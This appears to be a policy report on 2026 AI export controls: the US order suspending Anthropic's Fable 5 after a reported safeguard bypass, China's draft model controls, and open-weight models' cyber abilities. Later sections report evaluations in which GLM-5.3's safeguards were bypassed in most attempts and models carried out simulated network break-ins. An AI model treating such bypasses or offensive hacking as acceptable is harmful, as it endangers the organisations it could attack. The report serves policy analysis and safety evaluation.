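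He also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing this. But the order also covered Canadian programmers and British banks, and the firm calls that reach unprecedented. BIS could reply that a Chinese spy can open an account from anywhere, but that reasoning would extend a power meant for a few countries to every country.

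*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, suggests another defence for Anthropic, since the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. The exemption fits poorly because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy. Anthropic would also have struggled to argue both that its customers never received the model and that it had already published the model to them.

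The government has a case in principle. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, notes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that frontier models have the mix of civilian and military uses those controls exist to govern. The difficulty is in extending control from a technology to the use of a service built on it.

### Whether using a model is an export

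Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But API customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees and might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the bypass.

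A model's answers might count as technology if they contained, for example, information necessary for developing cyberattack software. The Harvard essay counters that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and that answers nobody has requested yet are at most "potential access". BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

The broadest theory, which Lutnick's order depended on, was that access itself counted as an export. The deemed export rule applies only when a company releases technology to a foreign person, so for ordinary users of Fable 5 the question was whether answering a prompt "releases" the model. A user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

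BIS had consistently said that this kind of use was not an export. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that foreigners could use American software remotely as long as they did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on that advice in building their businesses, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. If the order's reasoning applied generally, foreign customers of many other online services might need licences, particularly for tools that search for security flaws.

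Commerce could argue that models differ from ordinary software because a rival can copy their abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, which engineers can sometimes do. The regulations still exclude object code from the deemed export rule. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because distillation may recover much more of a model's value than reverse engineering recovers of a program's. Even so, the risk of distillation is a much better reason to limit customers who send huge numbers of queries than to bar a foreign student from asking a single question.

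Other laws might not have filled the gap. The Treasury Department can restrict some cloud services through sanctions, as it has for Russia, but its emergency powers do not cover "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other statutes.

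Legion dropped the case in July after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether Commerce may treat API access as an export. The 1990s encryption litigation ended similarly when the government relaxed its rules before the appeals court could rehear the case. An is-informed letter makes this outcome especially likely because officials can withdraw it as quickly as they issue it.

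Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

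Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power, since the House would hardly have voted to grant a power that BIS already had. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. The Senate sponsors wrote only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

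The bill might not settle the question for AI models anyway. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, and the Senate version covers access through "cloud infrastructure". According to IAPS's think-tank brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, that definition is too narrow even for rented computing. It probably would not cover a chatbot or an API. The November 2026 rule on remote access avoided the problem for chips by attaching licences to their shipment and to the data centres that hold them. BIS has no comparable shipment to license when a model stays on servers in the United States.

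### A named model or a published threshold

Lutnick's letter had advantages over a compute threshold. Officials did not have to use training compute to predict which models would be dangerous. They could respond to a particular weakness, act the same day and lift the control once Anthropic had dealt with it.

| | The June 2026 letter | A published compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Every model above the line |
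| Trigger | A reported bypass of one model's safeguards | Training compute |
| Time to take effect | Immediate | Usually months |
| What other developers learn | That Commerce may act, but not when | Which of their models need a licence |
| Effect of better safeguards | Commerce can lift the control | None, unless the rule allows for it |
| Effect of better algorithms | Officials can still name any capable model | Officials have to lower the threshold |
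| Main danger | Favouritism or retaliation | Missing dangerous models and restricting harmless ones |

The letter gave other developers almost no guidance on which abilities, or which failures of their safeguards, would lead to an order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could produce the same results as Fable 5, according to Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

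The lack of criteria also made it hard to rule out a political motive. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports speculation that the government had singled the company out. None of this proves retaliation, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. But a published standard would have let outsiders check whether Commerce was treating Anthropic the same way as its competitors.

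The procedure offered little protection either. Kessler said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve an is-informed letter. The order applied "until further notice", whereas the encryption rules of the 1990s nominally set a 90-day limit for decisions. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

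Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment found to pose unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's support for such a power suggests that it does not oppose all government control of releases, although a company may favour regulation in general and still resist the first order it receives.

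BIS could act quickly and still follow a public standard. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category on the control list, called 0Y521, once officials know which technical features worry them. Anthropic has proposed a method for rating bypasses and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The method would score each bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. If officials adopted their own version and published the score at which they would intervene, they could still send urgent letters, and other companies would know what to expect. Leaving the scoring to the companies would be unwise, because each has a reason to rate its own failures as minor.

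### Effect on the spread of capabilities

Foreign customers could use Fable 5 but could not copy its weights, so the order only cut off their access to a service. It did not stop rivals from training a comparable model or reading published methods, and its licence requirement would not have stopped anyone from stealing the weights.

The order did interrupt distillation. A foreign developer collecting Fable 5's answers had three days before the shutdown and then had to wait 18 days. Even if its project depended entirely on those answers, a delay of that length would have mattered little, since DeepSeek took about four months to match o1. The developer could also have used another model in the meantime. A permanent ban on foreign access would have been a more serious obstacle, but it would also have cut Anthropic off from most of the world's customers.

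The order was better suited to preventing misuse. For 18 days, nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5, and Anthropic had time to block it. How much harm this prevented depends on whether the bypass gave attackers anything they lacked, which Anthropic disputes. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. The same evidence suggests that a narrower order, requiring only that Anthropic repair the filter by a deadline, could have achieved most of the benefit with much less disruption.

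If the order had lasted, it might even have reduced the American lead. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign staff from the models they work on would make it very difficult for American laboratories to recruit the researchers they need. The AI Diffusion Rule had exempted permanent employees, and Lutnick restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff before he restored public access to Fable 5.

### GPT-5.6 and the threat of further orders

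On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to selected users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had previewed the model's capabilities to officials, who asked it to limit the release. It called the limited release a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

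OpenAI chose to stage the release of GPT-2 in 2019, but the delay for GPT-5.6 came at the government's request, and early access depended on who the customer was. A staged release like this can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. However, it protects the weights no better than an ordinary API release, and it gives the government's chosen partners an advantage over everyone else.

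OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary, but it came two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor to shut down its best models. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June framework.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was blunter in October. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, and is responsible for its relations with AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael called export controls an appropriate way to keep the labs in line and cited the old limits on encryption as a precedent. Those limits fared badly in court, which makes them an awkward precedent.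 Michael also said Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back Fable 5.

Such threats can make a voluntary framework close to compulsory for companies that sell access to closed models. Commerce could get Fable 5 switched off in an evening because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled every authorised copy. A developer that has posted a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

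## China's October 2026 draft controls on large models

On 16 October 2026, four months after the American order on Fable 5, China proposed export controls on its own large AI models. Foreigners could keep using most Chinese models over the internet, the kind of access that Lutnick's letter had cut off. But a developer would need a licence before handing over the technology behind its largest or best models. A separate regulation, in force since July, stops companies from passing on restricted technology by sending engineers abroad to teach it. China would therefore combine a threshold for models with a limit on sharing methods, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had a similar threshold but did little to protect methods.

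### The draft list and the registration duty

In Announcement No. 48 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an analysis of the announcement and its annex, found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October.

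The announcement also created a duty that took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology on the draft list. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October count too. The duty covers four situations:

- a transfer of ownership to someone abroad, such as the sale of intellectual property
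- a licence for someone abroad to use technology held in China
- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or controller of such technology
- any other export for which the ministry asks for registration

The exporter has to name the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The ministry learns who is exporting what, but the exporter does not need its approval, so registration is not a licence, as Token Runner points out.

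On 23 October the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The ministries' list does not mention open releases by name, but MiniMax evidently thought it prudent to register them. The form suits open releases badly because it requires a recipient and a country, and a developer that posts a model's weights online cannot know who will download them.

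The Ministry of Commerce has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, most recently in July 2025, when it added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation (*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, July 2025), took that addition as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in battery manufacturing. China has a second, partly overlapping system for goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, according to the law firm Han Kun's guide to export controls for AI companies (2026). A model left out of the catalogue could still be subject to that system.

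### Which technologies the draft covers

The annex would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The draft would also control models of any size based on their training data. It would prohibit the export of models that a company trains on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and then offers as a service. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would need a licence. This is probably because models can reveal parts of their training data, so exporting a model may also export some of that data.

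*No Getting Away: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, lists the draft's separate performance thresholds for agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The draft would restrict planning technology that can split a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. It would also restrict technology for running at least 60 agents at once, or for choosing among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy, if the system meets some further conditions. These thresholds come closer to measuring what a system can do than a count of operations does. But an agent's scores depend heavily on the tasks used to test it. Unless officials specify those tasks, a developer could test a capable agent on very hard problems and report a score of 85%, below the 90% cutoff.

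The draft defines two items by a dangerous use. It would prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. Either could cover a small, specialised model of the kind that the AI Diffusion Rule missed. The draft would also restrict designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors.

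### Weights, recipes and engineers

In an interview reported in *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revision of the Catalogue* (Xie Xiyao and Huang Taoming, Xinhua, 2026), a ministry spokesperson said that a company has exported a restricted technology if the technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad, which involves copying the weights there, counts as an export. By the same reasoning, the controls should also cover a restricted model's source code, unpublished training recipe and checkpoints (versions of the weights saved partway through training).

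Engineers who know a training method can also take that knowledge abroad. China's State Council rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026, address this risk. According to the law firm Zhong Lun's commentary on the rules (2026), investors need a licence to transfer restricted technology abroad by posting technical staff overseas, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training. They may not transfer prohibited technology by these means at all. Zhong Lun warns companies that completing the usual investment paperwork is not enough. A company that opens a research centre abroad must also check whether export controls cover the content of its staff training.

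The investment rules apply to whatever the catalogue lists. Once the catalogue includes large models, a Chinese developer with a laboratory in Singapore could need a licence before its engineers in Beijing tell their Singapore colleagues how they trained a 2-trillion-parameter model, even if no file leaves China. The AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted permanent employees, was much less restrictive.

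The Chinese approach is weaker against individuals. An engineer who resigns in Beijing and joins an American laboratory is not making an outbound investment, though trade secret laws may still apply. The approach also cannot recover a method that someone has already explained to a foreign colleague.

Nanfengchuang traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent that attracted wide attention in spring 2025. Its developer built it in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, the state planning agency blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that the deal was off. Under the draft, the developer of an agent like Manus that met the performance tests would have to register before transferring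 the technology to a Singapore company, so officials would learn of the move before an American buyer appeared.

### What stays open

The broadest exclusion is for online services. Chinese companies may offer restricted models to foreigners through an API, app, website or subscription software, and the ministry would not consider this an export of the model's technology. BIS long took the same view of remote access to software, until Lutnick departed from it in his letter.

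The exclusion protects most of the developers' foreign sales, but it still lets foreign laboratories distill restricted models whose weights they cannot obtain.

The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, which lets some weights leave the country. Developers normally have to shrink a large model before it will run on a phone or laptop, so the customer would usually get a much weaker model than the original. The exclusion's effect depends heavily on how large a model officials will call lightweight.

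Some other exports would need a licence but get it automatically. In an interview with CCTV News (2026), the ministry's spokesperson listed open-source releases of AI technology, data centres that Chinese firms build and run abroad, chip production at foreign factories, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The spokesperson said these companies could export almost as soon as they filed. A developer that installs a restricted model in its own overseas cloud could also get an automatic licence, since it keeps control of the weights.

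The spokesperson promised further help for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. A country's relations with Beijing may therefore affect how easily it can get the technology, much as an alliance with Washington did under the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The first open release

The controls do not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. This exemption does not apply to a model that its developer has kept private, so posting its weights for the first time would be an export. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans the Export of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that future open releases can get automatic licences, and Token Runner interprets the ministry's answers the same way.

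The most important open question about the draft is how automatic those licences will be. If officials approve every application, the licence is little more than advance notice, and Chinese open models will keep appearing as before. If officials can refuse or delay an application, they can stop a dangerous model before its release, which is their last chance to do so because the weights are then public and therefore exempt.

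The government might well want that power. If a Chinese developer built an open model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities as well as Mythos 5, it would be strange for the ministry to prohibit the export of malicious-code technology but automatically license the model's release to everyone. The specific ban might override the general promise about open source, but a developer would want to know whether it does before working for months on a release.

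Research papers raise a similar problem, because on a strict reading researchers might need a licence to publish. DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 is exempt because it is already public, but a new method behind a restricted model is secret until its inventors publish it. The spokesperson's examples of automatic licensing include open-source releases but not papers, although the list is open-ended. The ministry probably does not intend to require licences for papers, given its stated support for open exchange, but the final catalogue should settle the point.

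### Four Chinese models under the draft

The ministry has not said which models the draft would cover, and Token Runner declined to guess. Nanfengchuang applied the tests to four models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s report on open models (2026). The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro match those in *From 1.6 Trillion to 5 Trillion*, a post on the finance site Eastmoney.

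| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Are the weights public? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | Released version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | Yes, for the open version | Open version exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten rank | Yes | Released version exempt |

Three of the four models meet a test but would not be controlled, because their developers had already published the weights. The controls would apply to the fourth, ERNIE 5.0, from the search company Baidu. Baidu could sell access to it anywhere in the world but would need a licence to install it on a foreign bank's servers.

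An exemption for a released model should not cover everything connected with it. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, but any part of the training recipe it kept secret is not in the public domain. A private, improved version of the model might also need a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule gave developers an explicit allowance for additional training of published weights. Without a similar allowance, Chinese companies will have to ask how much they can change an open model before it counts as a new, restricted one.

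### Compute, size and rank as tests

None of Nanfengchuang's results depends on training compute, and the arithmetic suggests why. Most of the largest Chinese models are sparse, meaning that they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A 2-trillion-parameter model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3 would use about 110 billion, and training it on as much data as V3 would take

6 × (1.1 × 10^11) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 operations.

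That is a tenth of the compute threshold. To reach 10^26 operations, the developer would need about 150 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as were used for V3. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would take about 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train on V3's data and would meet both tests. A compute threshold alone would therefore not cover some of China's best models.

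Compute is also the hardest of the three quantities to check from outside. Anyone can count the parameters in an open model, but estimating its training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which the developer may not disclose. Officials can demand training records, as the EU does, but they still have to decide what counts as training compute. BIS needed separate technical notes for synthetic data and for models built on other models.

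Parameter count is simple and known before training starts, but this also makes the limit easy to avoid. A developer can stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and use the remaining compute to train on more data or extend reasoning training. It could also train a restricted model for use in China and distil it into a smaller one for export. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the top ten with four-fifths of the parameters that the draft allows, so a model can stay below the limit without losing much performance.

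The ranking test covers efficient models like V4-Pro. Unlike a compute threshold, it doesn't go out of date, because it applies to whichever models are currently in the top ten.

The ranking test's weakness is that a model's rank depends on other developers' models. For example, a private model with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would need an export licence if it ranked eighth in March. If three American companies released better models in April, it would drop to eleventh, and its developer could export the same weights freely in May. This makes sense for protecting a lead, since foreigners would have better models by then, but little sense for preventing misuse, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid in March could still do so in May.

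Public rankings are also easy to manipulate. A developer could keep its model off the leaderboards or submit a weaker version. Several variants of one model could take several places and push a competitor out of the top ten. A model that nobody outside the company has used has no public rank, so for a first release officials would have to rely on the developer's scores or run the tests themselves.

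| Test | How officials could check it | How a developer could avoid it | What happens as methods improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Training records | More efficient training | Misses increasingly capable models |
| 2 trillion parameters | Counting, once they have the weights | A slightly smaller model, or distillation | Misses capable small models |
| Global top ten | Public evaluations | Avoiding evaluations, or waiting for rivals | Keeps pace with the frontier |

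The combination is harder to evade than any single criterion. A developer that shrinks its model to escape the size limit may still rank in the top ten, and one that avoids public evaluations may still exceed the size limit. A model just under both fixed limits and off the leaderboards would escape the controls, but its developer would find it hard to sell abroad without letting customers know how good it is.

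### Beijing's aims

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Its spokesperson gave two main reasons for adding AI. The first is security, since hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, and the government wants AI to remain under human control. The second, which is in tension with the first, is to encourage open-source development and international cooperation.

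Commercial advantage is less apparent in the official explanation, but the design of the controls reflects it. The spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A technology that has fallen behind no longer gives China a lead, though it may be as useful to a criminal as before. The top-ten test is also based on relative standing.

Chinese officials had considered harsher measures. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before the draft appeared, describes closed-door talks that began in June and involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In July the consultancy Trivium China said Beijing was trying to balance the competitiveness of its models, security risks and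 its ability to control them. The October draft is much closer to the mild end of those options, at least for open models.

Commentary on the draft has stressed different parts of it. Nanfengchuang sees a new stage in which China puts technological sovereignty first. Analysts quoted in the state-run *Global Times* article *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) emphasise that companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. Reuters, as quoted by Token Runner, said the API exclusion could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad "while giving Beijing greater oversight".

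The Reuters reading fits the details best. The draft exempts API access and promises automatic licences for open releases, which a government that mainly wanted to keep capabilities at home would not do. It is strictest about private sales, private licences and the movement of expertise, the ways a foreign company could take over Chinese technology without Chinese users or the government sharing in the benefit, as in the case of Manus.

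The draft controls will probably do little to slow the spread of capabilities, since open releases will continue without delay if licences really are automatic. But the controls could slow the spread of methods that companies don't publish, and a ministry that already licenses each release could later start refusing some licences.

### Costs to Chinese developers

Companies that sell closed models would lose the most. Banks, hospitals and governments often want a model on their own servers so that confidential data stays there. Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need an ordinary licence to supply a restricted model this way, while an American competitor currently faces no equivalent control on weights. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) notes that Chinese companies expanding overseas would at least have more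 clearly defined restrictions. That clarity has some value to companies that saw the government unwind the Manus sale after it had gone through.

The draft also gives developers a reason to publish their model weights. A company that wants to provide a restricted model to one carefully chosen foreign customer has to apply for a licence and may be refused. If it releases the same weights publicly, it gets a licence automatically, and the customer can download them. This is a poor way to prevent misuse, because the wider release faces the lighter control. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since open models help Chinese companies win users abroad, but a developer that depends on selling private copies could avoid the application process only by giving its product away.

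The draft controls could also hurt founders and investors. Selling a company to a foreign buyer is a common way to recover an investment in AI, and the new duty gives the ministry notice before the buyer receives the technology. Some investors may pay less for Chinese AI companies or push founders to start their companies abroad, before there is any restricted technology to export.

Foreign customers may also hedge. Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advised businesses that depend on one to keep a backup provider, because future releases might not arrive immediately or with downloadable weights. The draft makes that advice less urgent for open models, though the doubt about first releases remains. Chinese developers kept publishing while they waited for an answer. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, EconoTimes reported in *China Proposes AI Cyber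 Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) that GLM-5.3's weights were available to download.

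## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: what open-weight releases do to model controls

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly required a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5. In November Moonshot AI posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. Britain's AI Security Institute found the two models about equally good at attacking simulated computer networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce had withdrawn its order by then, but even if it had remained in force, it would not have applied to a Chinese company publishing its own model.

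Two earlier Chinese releases, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had already given the public strong hacking tools over the summer.

### The two releases

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and published its weights by 27 July. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but waited two weeks to publish its weights. Cornelißen reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed stronger safeguards first.

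| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | By 27 July 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion work on each token | 753 billion |
| Licence | Moonshot's own; large hosting companies need a separate agreement | Z.ai's own, close to the permissive MIT licence |
| Rough training compute | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, if trained on as much data as GLM-5 | 7 × 10^24 FLOP for GLM-5, an earlier model of similar size |

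The parameter counts come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* and noze's *GLM-5.3*. Moonshot's licence requires a company that sells access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once its group's revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months. Willison (2026) credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

The compute figures use the six-times rule, which estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of training tokens. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens with 40 billion active parameters, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates lower totals for two earlier models, at 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5 and 4.4 × 10^24 for GLM-4.7.

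The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover Kimi K3 but could miss GLM-5.3, even though GLM-5.3 is better at cyberattacks. To bring a model like GLM-5 over the threshold, Z.ai's later training would have had to increase the total compute by nearly half.

That later training seems to have mattered a great deal. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier, in June, and the company attributes the improvement to post-training, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Z.ai reported that its score on ExploitBench, a test of writing *exploits* (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Government testers had measured 24% for GLM-5.2, which is some reason to trust Z.ai's numbers.

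### What the testers found

The UK's AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot released the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

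The testers also ran a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network of about 20 machines, which they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

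A model that succeeds in one run out of ten is good enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one run of this exercise costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so an attacker's odds against a well-run company would be worse. The one-in-ten rate is also uncertain because it rests on a single success.

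In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular reported in October that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had earlier tested Kimi K3 on a harder set of problems, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports progress but no verified solutions.

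In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. They got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers think open models are unsafe, but its view of GLM-5.3's abilities fits with CAISI's. CAISI's government testers had also found Kimi K3's safeguards equally ineffective.

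### How far open models are behind

Estimates of the lag between closed and open models depend on what people measure and when they start counting. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and averages the lag since January 2026.

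AISI compared cyber skills directly by giving each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten runs at the simulated break-in, then finding the closed model that performed about as well. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on the short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it, on the break-in. AISI trusts the short-task result more because it draws on more tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison for GLM-5.3.

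| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days at release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Ergo (Amazon) | General | 175 days at release |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
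| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, matching Mythos 5 | Cyber | About 5 months |

Raschka's figures are the lowest partly because they are taken on the day an open model is released, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If no other open model overtook Kimi K3 in the 100 days before its successor, the average lag over that period was 145 days (95 at release plus an average of 50 more), which is closer to the other estimates.

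AISI found that the cyber gap had shrunk from its 2025 range of 6 to 10 months, and in December it judged that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July. Raschka's figures show no steady trend, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024. All of these estimates are based on public release dates, so they exclude any time a closed developer kept a model to itself.

The cyber lag is the useful number for defenders because it is roughly how long banks, hospitals and software companies have to fix the flaws that the best closed models can find before anyone can look for them with a downloaded model. Even if the lag stays at five months, the danger can grow, because the abilities that open-weight models gain after that delay keep getting stronger.

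### Why nobody can undo a release

Z.ai could not switch GLM-5.3 off and bring it back with a better filter, as Anthropic could with Fable 5. By 2 September, five days after the release, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash more than 441,000 times, by noze's count. Some of these were repeat downloads by the same people, but each may have left a copy on a private machine. Taking the original file offline would not remove these copies, and their owners can pass them on.

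The best safeguards on closed models are outside the model. Filters check requests and answers, staff look for signs of abuse, and the developer can ban a customer. These safeguards work because every request passes through the developer's computers, so someone who runs a downloaded model on a private server can leave them out.

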